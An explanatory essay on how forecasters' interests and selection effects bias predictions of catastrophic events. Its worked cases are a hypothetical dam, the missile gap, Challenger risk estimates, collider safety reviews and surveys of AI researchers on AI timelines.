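# How the Interests of Forecasters and Stakeholders Bias Predictions of Transformative or Catastrophic Events

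## How an interest can distort a prediction

A forecaster is biased when their forecasts miss in a consistent direction. One common cause is that the forecaster, or whoever pays them, stands to gain or lose from the prediction. The problem is worst for large, rare and contested events such as wars, earthquakes, pandemics or the arrival of advanced AI, because the people who know most about them usually have a stake in them.

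In a hypothetical case, an old earth dam stands above a town, and three parties each estimate the chance that it will fail within ten years. The dam's owner says 2%, its insurer says 10%, and the town council says 20%. A ministry official has to decide whether to pay for repairs, and wants to know how much of this spread comes from differing judgments about the dam and how much from what each party wants.

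### Three kinds of stake

A party's stake in an event is what it gains or loses depending on whether the event happens. Here all three parties want the dam to hold, because if it burst, the owner would lose its dam, the insurer would have to make a large payout and the town would lose its houses.

The parties differ in their stake in belief, which is what a party gains or loses if others believe the prediction, whatever then happens to the dam. The owner keeps its licence and puts off expensive work if the regulator believes 2%. The insurer can charge a higher premium if the owner believes 10%. For the council, a high figure may bring in money for repairs but will also lower house prices. Anyone who finds that a party has a stake in belief therefore still has to work out whether it gives the party reason to want a higher figure, a lower one, or both.

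A stake in accuracy is what a forecaster gains or loses by being seen to be right or wrong. The engineer who signed the owner's 2% has one. Such a stake can do harm, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a case. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people, prosecutors charged a group of seismologists with failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 and upheld a reduced sentence for the official. An engineer who expects prison after a missed failure, but only complaints after a false alarm, has a good reason to overstate the danger.

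### Five routes from interest to error

An interest can bias a forecast only through some mechanism that changes the stated number. There are at least five such mechanisms.

| Route | What happens | At the dam | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bias arises from who becomes a forecaster or who gets asked, even if each answers honestly | The owner hires an engineer who has always thought well of old earth dams | Find out who else could have answered, and ask them |
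| Motivated reasoning | A person sincerely believes what it suits that person to believe | The owner's staff take an ambiguous seepage reading as harmless | Give the same evidence to people with the opposite stake |
| Shading | A person knowingly reports a forecast that differs from the belief, because the report pays better | The council's engineer believes 20% and says 50% to get the repair money | Compare the public figure with private figures and with conduct |
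| Withholding | A party keeps back a forecast, or the evidence for it, because publishing it would cost something | The insurer has a newer survey and leaves it in a drawer | Ask which studies exist, published or not |
| Outcome manipulation | A party acts to make the event happen or not happen because of a stake in the prediction | A contractor who has bet on failure leaves the spillway blocked | Ask who can touch the dam, and what they have riding on it |

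Ordinary repairs do not count as outcome manipulation, even though they can make a sound warning look wrong. If the council's 20% estimate frightens the owner into rebuilding the spillway, the dam will probably stand, but the estimate may have been right when the council made it.

Selection and motivated reasoning can bias a prediction without any dishonesty, so no single check will catch every distortion. An investigator who searches the owner's correspondence for a higher private estimate may catch shading, but she will find nothing if the engineer believes his 2%. Suppose five competent engineers honestly put the chance at 2%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. The average is a little over 15%, but an owner who hires only the engineer with the lowest estimate publishes an honest 2%, and questioning that engineer will not reveal the problem.

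An interest can bias even a sincere prediction. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired up 98 business students and randomly made one of each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a $100,000 suit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27-page file and guessed what a judge had awarded on the basis of it, with money or course credit for a close guess. In the 26 pairs given no further instruction, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 higher than defendants. In the other 23 pairs, who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was $4,676, which was smaller than its standard error. In the researchers' earlier work, telling participants about the bias had not reduced it; they expected the other side to be biased but thought themselves immune.

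The experiment does not establish the mechanism. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, points out that students preparing to argue a case may read for their own side and remember what they read. He tried to rule out this explanation by having 145 Oxford students predict a later price of wheat from price charts, with no case to argue. Some students, the "farmers", earned more if the price was high, and others, the "bakers", earned more if it was low. Farmers predicted higher prices than bakers, and raising the top bonus for accuracy from £1 to £5 did not shrink the difference. However, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, report that a later attempt to repeat the result found the opposite tendency.

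Five experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, with 1,714 participants, suggest that fear contributes more to wishful thinking than hope does. Participants had to identify which of two patterns had appeared on a screen, and one of the patterns meant a possible electric shock or loss of money. They recognised the threatening pattern less often, although their answer had no effect on whether the shock came. The bias disappeared when the experiment used gains instead of losses. Engelmann and colleagues also varied the reward for accuracy by factors of up to 200. This made no difference to the bias in the first three experiments, and in the fourth a higher reward reduced it only among participants who used the chance to look longer and more carefully.

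If something similar happens outside the laboratory, the townspeople may sincerely underestimate the danger while their council has a reason to exaggerate it. However, judging a flashed pattern is very different from living below a dam for ten years. An earlier meta-analysis, which Engelmann and colleagues cite, also found that wishes affect people's outright predictions but found no such effect on their stated probabilities. There is fairly good evidence that motivated reasoning happens, but much weaker evidence about how far, or in which direction, it shifts a stated probability such as 2% or 20%.

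### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

Neither outcome refutes the council's 20% forecast. If the dam stands, the council can answer that it gave an 80% chance of that. People therefore usually judge a probability forecaster on many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about one in five of the dams that a well-calibrated engineer gives a 20% chance of failing will fail.

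Calibration alone is not much of an achievement. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration over those days and has told nobody when to carry an umbrella. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a measure that would reward the more useful forecaster without tempting anyone to write down a number other than the one he believed, a practice that he called "hedging" or "playing the system". The score that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed now carries his name. In the simple form that *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier's original version adds the squared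 errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure. On that scale, ten real forecasts in his paper scored 0.19, while saying 30% on each of the ten days would have scored 0.42.)

Now take the council's engineer, who believes that the chance of failure is 20%, and ask what score she should expect if she reports some number q. With probability 0.2 the dam fails and she scores (1 − q)²; with probability 0.8 it stands and she scores q². So

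expected score = 0.2 × (1 − q)² + 0.8 × q².

If she reports her belief, this comes to 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she reports 50%, it comes to 0.25. The formula simplifies to 0.16 + (q − 0.2)², so any departure from 20%, up or down, raises this value. The 0.16 that remains when she reports her belief reflects the uncertainty she sees in the dam.

This property makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters who care only about their expected score do best by reporting the probability they believe. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well, and the Brier score is also strictly proper.

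The incentive to report honestly depends heavily on the forecaster caring only about the score. Reporting 50% worsens the engineer's expected score by 0.09, but she may accept that if the report brings the town several million in repair money. Her stake is in what others believe. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) shows that a stake in the event itself can also distort a report, though less visibly. If a forecaster values every extra dollar equally, her best report is still what she believes. But consider a shopkeeper below the dam who will be poor if it bursts and who is paid according to her Brier score. A high report pays best if the dam bursts, which is when she would most need the money, so she does well to report a higher probability than she believes, as a kind of insurance. Scoring rules also do nothing about selection, since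 the cheerful engineer already reports what he believes.

An outsider also cannot tell from a record of scores whether a forecaster has shaded the predictions. In a paper on verifying weather forecasts, Brooks and Doswell (1996) borrow a distinction between how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgment and how well it matches what happens. They could measure how well the forecasts they studied matched the weather, but acknowledged that they could not assess whether those forecasts matched the forecasters' judgment.

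### Why being proved wrong does so little here

Weather forecasters learn each morning whether the previous day's forecast was right. With such frequent feedback, reputation and habit can correct much of their error, whatever their interests. Predictions about the dam get almost no such feedback.

Suppose that the ministry's official starts out undecided between the owner's 2% and the council's 20%, and that the dam then stands for ten years. The chance of this was 98% on the owner's figure and 80% on the council's, so a decade of waiting should move the official only from even odds to about 55% in favour of the owner. A failure would move the official much further, to about 91% in favour of the council, but it would come too late for the repairs. Fifty similar dams would help, because the owner's figure implies one failure among them and the council's implies ten. But there may not be fifty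 similar dams, and a first-of-its-kind event has no similar cases at all. The delay makes the problem worse, because by the time anyone can check the forecast, the engineer who signed it may have retired and the owner will have had ten years' use of the licence. Scoring rules cannot fully make up for this, because forecasts can be scored only once outcomes are known, and preferably many of them.

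People also tend to look back at forecasts only after a disaster, which can make someone who always predicts disaster seem unusually accurate. Lerch and colleagues simulated this with two forecasters. One made the best possible use of the available information, and the other, the "extremist", added a large constant to every one of the first forecaster's predictions. Over all 10,000 cases, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

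### What an interest proves

The owner's stake does not show that the 2% is wrong. Dismissing a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy, and logic textbooks call it a circumstantial ad hominem when the objection is that the speaker profits from the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives the example of industrialists whose studies find that their factories pollute within the legal limits. The studies serve the industrialists' interests but may still be sound.

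Not every philosopher agrees that this is a fallacy, as the title of *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* shows. Woods argues in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem* that pointing to an interest can properly raise a doubt, provided that the conclusion stays presumptive and provisional. That position suits forecasts well. If the owner offers only a figure of 2%, the reader has only the owner's word for it, and the owner's motives affect how much that word is worth. If the owner publishes the seepage readings and the calculation, other engineers can check both, and the motive no longer bears on whether the calculation is right, though it is still worth asking about readings that the owner did not publish.

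Suppose the dam's owner offers no evidence and would have said 2% whether the dam was sound or rotten. Then the statement carries no information, and the reader should go back to whatever estimate seemed reasonable before hearing it. People easily move from "he would say that" to "so the true figure must be high", which treats an uninformative statement as evidence for the opposite. Rejecting every interested forecast also leaves the reader with nothing to learn from the owner, who wants a licence, the insurer, who wants a premium, or the council, which wants repair money.

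The lack of a visible interest does not prove that a prediction is sound. A retired professor from another country has no licence, premium or house at risk, but he may never have seen the dam, whereas the owner's staff walk along it every week. He may have made his name by arguing that dams of this type fail, and a newspaper may have called him because of it. That gives him a stake in being right that a declaration of financial interests would miss. Or he may have no stake at all and still be wrong about the spillway. If he says 12%, the ministry needs to see his working as much as the owner's.

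## Listing who gains and who loses

Even at the dam, with only three parties, it is easy to lose track of what each one wants the ministry to believe. It helps to list the stakes in a table, with one row for each party, before looking closely at anyone's forecast.

### Filling in and reading a row

The investigator first states the event with a date and a unit ("the dam fails within ten years"). The investigator then lists the forecaster, whoever pays the forecaster, the people who would suffer the loss, and anyone whose conduct the forecast is about. People in the same organisation who face different consequences need separate rows. The dam owner's row is shown below, with the columns running down the page to leave room for comments.

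| Column | Entry for the dam's owner | Likely effect on the owner's figure |
|---|---|---|
| If the event happens | Loses the dam and faces claims from the town | Uncertain: dread can lead people to overlook a danger or to dwell on it |
| If it does not happen | Keeps the income from the dam | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| If others believe the forecast | Keeps the licence and puts off repairs | Pulls the figure down |
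| If the forecast proves wrong | Has to explain in court why it ignored the danger | Pulls the figure up, if the owner thinks failure likely enough to worry about |
| What the party can do about the event | Can repair the spillway or lower the water | None directly, but the owner can change the true risk |

The entry for what a forecaster gains by being believed usually shows the direction of bias most clearly, because the forecaster can get that benefit simply by stating a number, while the penalty for being wrong may never come. By its own estimate, the owner has a 98% chance of never having to explain anything, so its forecast is probably biased downward.

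The council's row is harder to fill in. Suppose a high figure would bring in £3 million for repairs but take between £1 million and £5 million off house values. The town could end up anywhere from £2 million ahead to £2 million behind, so the right entry is "unclear" until someone narrows down the effect on house prices. Splitting the row by person can help, because the treasurer may think mostly about the repair money, while a councillor who is about to sell a house may care more about its price.

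Investigators should also write down the direction of bias they expect before they see the party's figure. Otherwise they can usually find a motive to fit whatever figure they see.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The Soviet Union had announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched the first artificial satellites that autumn. American intelligence agencies had to estimate jointly how many missiles it would have ready to fire, and an agency that disagreed could attach a dissenting footnote.

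The armed services were also competing for money. According to Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*, the Air Force wanted to replace its older bombers faster, the Navy wanted to replace ships and the Army wanted to modernise its weapons. Most of the entries under "belief" below are inferred from wishes like these.

| Party | If the Soviets build a large force | If they do not | If others believe a high figure | If its own figure proves wrong | What it can do |
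|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | Its bomber bases become vulnerable | Its bases are safer, but new weapons are harder to justify | Has a stronger case for bombers and missiles | Too low: exposed bases. Too high: wasted money | Press for American weapons |
| Army | The country is in danger | Competes for money on better terms | May lose money to the Air Force | Too low: blame for a surprise. Too high: lost funds | Little |
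| Navy | The country is in danger | Competes for money on better terms | Missile submarines look more valuable, but the Air Force may get the money | As for the Army | Build missile submarines |
| CIA | Must have given warning | Must not have cried wolf | Senators stop attacking it, but the president's defence policy looks weak | Loses trust either way | Collect more evidence |
| Soviet government | Gains military power | Saves money | Gains leverage abroad, but may provoke an American build-up | Its bluff collapses | Decide how many missiles to build |

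According to the list, the Air Force had an interest in high estimates and the Army probably had an interest in low ones. The Navy's interest is unclear, because a suspicious reader could explain either a high or a low estimate. The Navy estimated low, which such a reader can attribute to its rivalry with the Air Force. If it had estimated high, the reader could have pointed to its new Polaris submarines, which would survive an attack on air bases.

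Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, conclude that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate suited the short-term interests of the military services. However, they were writing a CIA history, and the CIA was a party to the dispute, so the figures are a better guide than their conclusion. The February 1960 figures come from the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, and the rest come from Parkinson and Potter.

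| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Army and Navy | Joint estimate, or CIA director's choice | Air Force | Later count of launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | About 140 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | No separate figure | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | "A few" | 50–100 | At least 120 | 4 |
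| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |

The dissents run in the direction the stakes suggest, including those over bombers. In February 1960, the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 200 heavy bombers in mid-1964, the majority expected 120, and the Army expected 75. The *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a White House comparison of earlier estimates, records a similar disagreement over the bomber figures of 1957.

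Yet the services' interests cannot account for most of the error. The Air Force's February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was only about 45 launchers higher than the Army and Navy's, which was itself about 136 too high. The actual number was four, below both forecasts and far below their average of about 160.

All the agencies saw the Soviet Union testing a missile called the SS-6 and wrongly assumed it would deploy the missile widely. The SS-6 was large and hard to handle, its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and the Soviet government chose to deploy only a few. American spy planes had seen no launch sites, but they had covered too little of the country to rule out a wide deployment. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) adds that the estimators would have preferred to give no numbers, but that defence planners needed them.

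The Air Force also gave reasons for its higher figures. It believed that the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority", whereas the majority thought the Soviets would settle for a force large enough to deter an attack or strike first. The Air Force also thought the missile was more accurate and reliable than the majority did. It estimated that 185 launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviet Union a reasonably high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases, while the majority thought a very high assurance would take 400 to 500. The agencies could therefore nearly agree on the number of launchers and still disagree about the danger. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1963 was 640 missiles on launchers but 800 in total, so anyone who compared one agency's total with another's launchers would have mistaken a difference in units for a disagreement.

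Better evidence ought to shrink a disagreement that comes from poor information. The Air Force had a closely held list of suspected launch sites, and in the spring of 1960 a joint working group examined about 95 locations and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Satellite photographs and documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer, followed. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented again and predicted a much faster build-up than the majority. Because it kept dissenting as the evidence improved, missing information is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Either an interest in new weapons or a fixed conviction about Soviet aims could explain its persistence. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates at the CIA, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz*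 (1986) that the large disparities did not appear at the beginning, although the services presumably had budgets to defend then too.

### The Challenger estimates

In January 1986, a seal failed in one of the space shuttle Challenger's solid-fuel booster rockets, and the shuttle broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

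Feynman also collected four estimates (in brackets below) of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail. The main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

| Party | If a shuttle is lost | If it flies safely | If others believe the risk is tiny | If a low figure proves wrong | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers (1 in 100,000) | Lose a crew, a vehicle and public trust | Keep to the launch schedule | Find it easier to secure funds | Face an inquiry | Delay or cancel launches |
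| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre (1 in 300) | Lose a crew and may share the blame | Keep working on the shuttle | Keep the programme, but have less chance of getting faults fixed | Share the blame | Find faults and argue for delay |
| Rocketdyne, the engine maker (1 in 10,000) | May lose its contract | Keeps its contract | Looks like a reliable supplier | Loses its reputation | Improve the engines |
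| Independent engineer advising NASA (1 or 2 in 100) | Little direct loss | Little direct gain | Perhaps more consulting work | Loses some reputation | Advise |

The interests listed in the managers' row clearly favour a low estimate of the risk, and the managers gave the lowest. But no one could have predicted the sizes of the estimates from the table. Rocketdyne made the engines and had at least as obvious a reason to praise them, yet its estimate was ten times the managers'. The Marshall engineers worked for the same agency as the managers and gave an estimate more than 300 times as high.

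Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have shaded it to assure the government of NASA's perfection and protect its funding. Or they may have sincerely believed it, which would mean they had hardly been listening to their engineers.

Some of the gap may also come from what the managers meant by the number. In a 1985 document, NASA argued that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The managers also gave roughly the same figure for the engines alone as for the whole shuttle. That leaves almost no risk for the boosters or other parts, so it seems nobody calculated the figure by adding up the risks of the parts. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but some at NASA proposed to count only a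 blade that had broken completely, and by that standard no engine had yet failed.

Flight records supported the higher estimates. NASA's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman accepted that the rate for mature designs might be 1 in 50, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but he doubted anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew.

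The shuttle's flight record could not have settled the argument before the accident. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but there was a 79% chance of that even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight. Challenger's loss on the 25th flight was much more informative. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but only 1 in 4,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

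### Physicists judging their own colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start a particle collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the ordinary matter it touched and eventually consume the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to assess the danger. Three others published their own assessment from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which was planning a similar experiment. Both groups concluded that RHIC was safe.

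In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the legal scholar Eric Johnson reports that the American judge Richard Posner observed that every member of the Brookhaven panel either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted the results for his own theoretical work.

| Party | If a disaster happens | If it does not | If others believe its assessment | If its assessment proves wrong | What it can do |
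|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven panel | Die with everyone else | Get data for their research | RHIC starts on time | Nobody survives to blame them | Advise delay or further study |
| CERN team | Die with everyone else | Can pursue CERN's own experiment | CERN's experiment faces fewer objections, though a delay at Brookhaven might have put CERN ahead | Nobody survives to blame them | Advise delay or further study |
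| Outside critics | Die with everyone else | Lose little | Gain attention and credit for finding flaws | Lose little, since a call for caution is hard to refute | Publish and campaign |

The physicists wanted to stay alive, so they had a strong reason to judge the risk correctly, but not necessarily to set the same standard of safety as the public. Each stood to suffer only one of some six billion deaths in a catastrophe, but to gain a much larger share of the scientific benefit. A risk that a keen researcher would happily take with his own life may be far too high to impose on everyone else.

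In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) criticized the safety standard applied to colliders. The Brookhaven panel had argued that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. Kent read the panel's most cautious version of this argument as showing only that the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life was below about 1 in 10,000. The panel called this "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people at risk, a 1 in 10,000 chance amounts to 600,000 expected deaths. The CERN team's main limit, 1 in 50 million, still amounts to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

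The CERN team had also written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit on the risk works out to 1 in 500 million per year. At that rate, running the collider for 500 million years would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

These numbers are upper limits. Kent stressed that the true risk might be zero, and would be exactly zero if current theory was correct.

In 2015 Kent suggested how the panel might have made an honest mistake. If disaster at RHIC were almost certain, then on the panel's cautious assumptions cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would be about e^(−10,000), or practically zero, so its survival rules out near-certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only about one such strangelet, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be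 e^(−1), or 37%. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size. A physicist could easily miss this without meaning to mislead anyone, although someone with a stake in the answer may be less inclined to check a reassuring result.

The panel responded well to criticism. It withdrew the word "comfortable" and refined its calculations, which lowered the limit to about 1 in 100,000. In the revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues rest their case mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) to last long enough to be dangerous and to carry a negative charge, and the collider to be able to make them. The panel gave reasons to doubt each condition. It also explained how the Moon argument could fail, for example if only collisions between gold nuclei produced strangelets.

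Kent set the theoretical case aside without disputing it and asked whether the limits were reassuring on their own. So the two sides disagreed mainly about how much proof of safety the public should have before the experiment began, whereas the Air Force and Navy had offered rival probabilities. An interest can influence how much proof someone considers enough, even when all the physics is right.

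### Common mistakes

Posner's complaint was about research plans and careers, interests that people often miss because they look only for money. Reputation matters to institutions as well. According to Johnson, Robert Jaffe, a member of the Brookhaven panel, told a newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1999 that people would accuse the director of neglecting safety if he ignored an "absurd" safety question, but would conclude that the danger was real if he appointed a panel.

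Another mistake is to list only one side's stakes. An investigator who listed only American agencies would have overlooked the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, who announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. Penkovsky later called the missile gap a hoax and said that Khrushchev wanted to create the impression of a huge programme when there was almost none. Critics of colliders and of companies that build advanced AI have stakes too. Posner and the astronomer Martin Rees, who also criticised the RHIC assessments, both wrote books about catastrophic risks. Kent deliberately took the role of a contrarian in a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, so it is a search for flaws and not a balanced estimate. The panel's errors had made RHIC look safer than its evidence showed,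 but Kent made an error in the opposite direction, which doubled the panel's most cautious limit to 1 in 5,000. He corrected it in 2015, after Johnson had failed to reproduce the figure.

A stake alone does not establish bias. CERN helped to pay for Kent's critique, and a reader who knew only that might have expected it to be lenient toward CERN's physicists. The apparent conflict of interest was even greater for CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) found no danger, but CERN's management had commissioned the review and four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticizes physicists for replacing earlier safety arguments as new theories undermined them, but adds that this does not show the LHC to be dangerous.

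Anyone can check the review's central calculation. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's surface area and age gives more than 3 × 10²² such collisions, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Ellis and colleagues raise the objection that the comparison may be unfair, since particles from cosmic-ray collisions fly off at high speed, while some made at the LHC could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. They answer it partly by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast particles and have survived.

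## Checking who was asked

A table of stakes covers only people who have made a forecast, so it leaves out those who never entered the field, were never invited or never replied. Their absence can bias a panel even if every member is honest. For example, the forecast would be biased if the dam's owner hired only the most optimistic of five honest engineers.

### How honest answers can produce a biased average

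Suppose many equally well-informed people privately estimate how many years will pass before some event. Their estimates are normally distributed, with a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 20. Only those who estimate less than 30 years think the subject urgent enough to make a career of it. A journalist then surveys the people who work in the field.

The cut-off of 30 is half a standard deviation below the mean, and about 31% of people fall below it. To find how far their average lies below everyone's, divide the height of the standard bell curve at that point (0.352) by the share of people below it (0.309), and multiply by the standard deviation:

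average in the field = 40 − 20 × (0.352 ÷ 0.309) ≈ 17 years.

Nobody has lied or reasoned badly, yet the field's average is 23 years lower than the average of everyone with the same information. (A bell curve also gives a few people negative estimates, which make no sense here. Leaving them out raises the field's average to about 19.)

Asking more people in the field does not help. A random sample of 1,000 of them would estimate their average to within about eight months, but that average would still be close to 17 years. Their estimates would also vary less than those of the wider population, with a standard deviation of only about 10 years, and a reader could easily mistake this for agreement reached through expertise.

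People outside the field average about 50 years, because the cut-off has removed the lowest estimates from their group. The gap between insiders and outsiders is 33 years, ten more than the bias in the field's average, so anyone who treats the whole gap as the insiders' bias will overcorrect.

In a real field, people also learn after they join. Suppose the evidence available to insiders supports an estimate of 25 years, and each member settles halfway between that and the estimate they joined with. The field's average becomes 21. If randomly chosen people had learned the same things, their average would be between 32 and 33, so selection now accounts for only 11 or 12 years. But an observer who sees only the insiders' 21 and the outsiders' 50 cannot tell how much of the difference comes from knowledge.

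Selection causes more bias when opinions vary widely. If the standard deviation were 5 years instead of 20, and the cut-off stayed half a standard deviation below the mean, the bias would be under 6 years. Opinions about AI vary greatly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of experts on the chance that, by 2040, AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

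This arithmetic doesn't show which average is right. If the event comes in ten years, the field's average of 17 will have been much closer than the population's 40. Calling a panel biased by selection means comparing it with equally informed people who were not selected, and those people may be wrong too.

### Are AI researchers selected for optimism?

AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, applies this reasoning to predictions of human-level AI in an undated page titled *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. The group argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI research, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. "Optimism" here means expecting AI early, so it includes people who dread it.

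AI Impacts took its data from a collection of public predictions assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The median AGI researcher predicted human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. People outside AI gave even later dates, and futurists gave slightly earlier ones than the AGI researchers, though these samples were small. Most of the predictions also came from groups that gave earlier dates. AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 statements since 2000, and other AI researchers made 16. About 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts knew of targeted one of these two groups.

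AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise could explain the gaps, since AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it. It also mentioned wishful thinking and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Because several factors could have widened the gaps, it reasoned that the selection bias was probably no larger than the gaps. Yet it also wrote that the bias "appears to be decades". An upper limit of two decades would also allow a bias of five years, so the data support the direction of the bias better than its claimed size.

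Even without selection, people could predict early dates because they want to live to see AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 dated predictions from MIRI's collection. If people predict what they hope to see, their dates should cluster shortly before the end of their expected lifespans, so young people should give later dates than old people. Armstrong and Sotala found no such cluster. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. This result counts against a link with the predictor's age, but it does not rule out a general preference for dates near enough to be exciting. Armstrong and Sotala also could not distinguish the experts' predictions from the non-experts', which weakens the case that people who enter the field give much earlier dates.

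The claim that experts predict AI decades too early now looks like a doubtful basis for correcting their forecasts. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Adding two decades to the 2016 date to correct for optimism would have given 2081, but the researchers' later forecasts were all earlier than 2061.

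A later survey of similar people doesn't show whether the forecasts were accurate, however. Better evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its panel, LEAP, in which FRI asks computer scientists, economists and other specialists for numerical forecasts about AI each month. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), FRI said that recent results on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, the experts' error is the opposite of the one AI Impacts warned about, at least on benchmarks.

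The experts may still have been selected for optimism. They can expect AI earlier than equally informed outsiders would and still expect it too late. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the public expected less progress than LEAP's experts on 71% of the panel's forecasts. Benchmark scores are also far from the automation of every task, and progress toward full automation could be slow.

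The wording of a question can also affect forecasts more than the supposed bias does. In the newest survey, researchers' estimate for when machines could do every *task* was 2042, but their estimate for every *occupation* was 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart. It would be rash to add or subtract two decades to correct for selection when a change of wording can shift a forecast by much more.

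### Comparing differently selected groups

Two groups that entered a study by different routes are unlikely to share the same selection bias, so comparing them can reveal a bias that neither group would notice in itself. FRI made such a comparison in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It recruited 89 experts, mostly on particular threats to humanity, and 80 superforecasters, who were chosen for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments on short-range questions.

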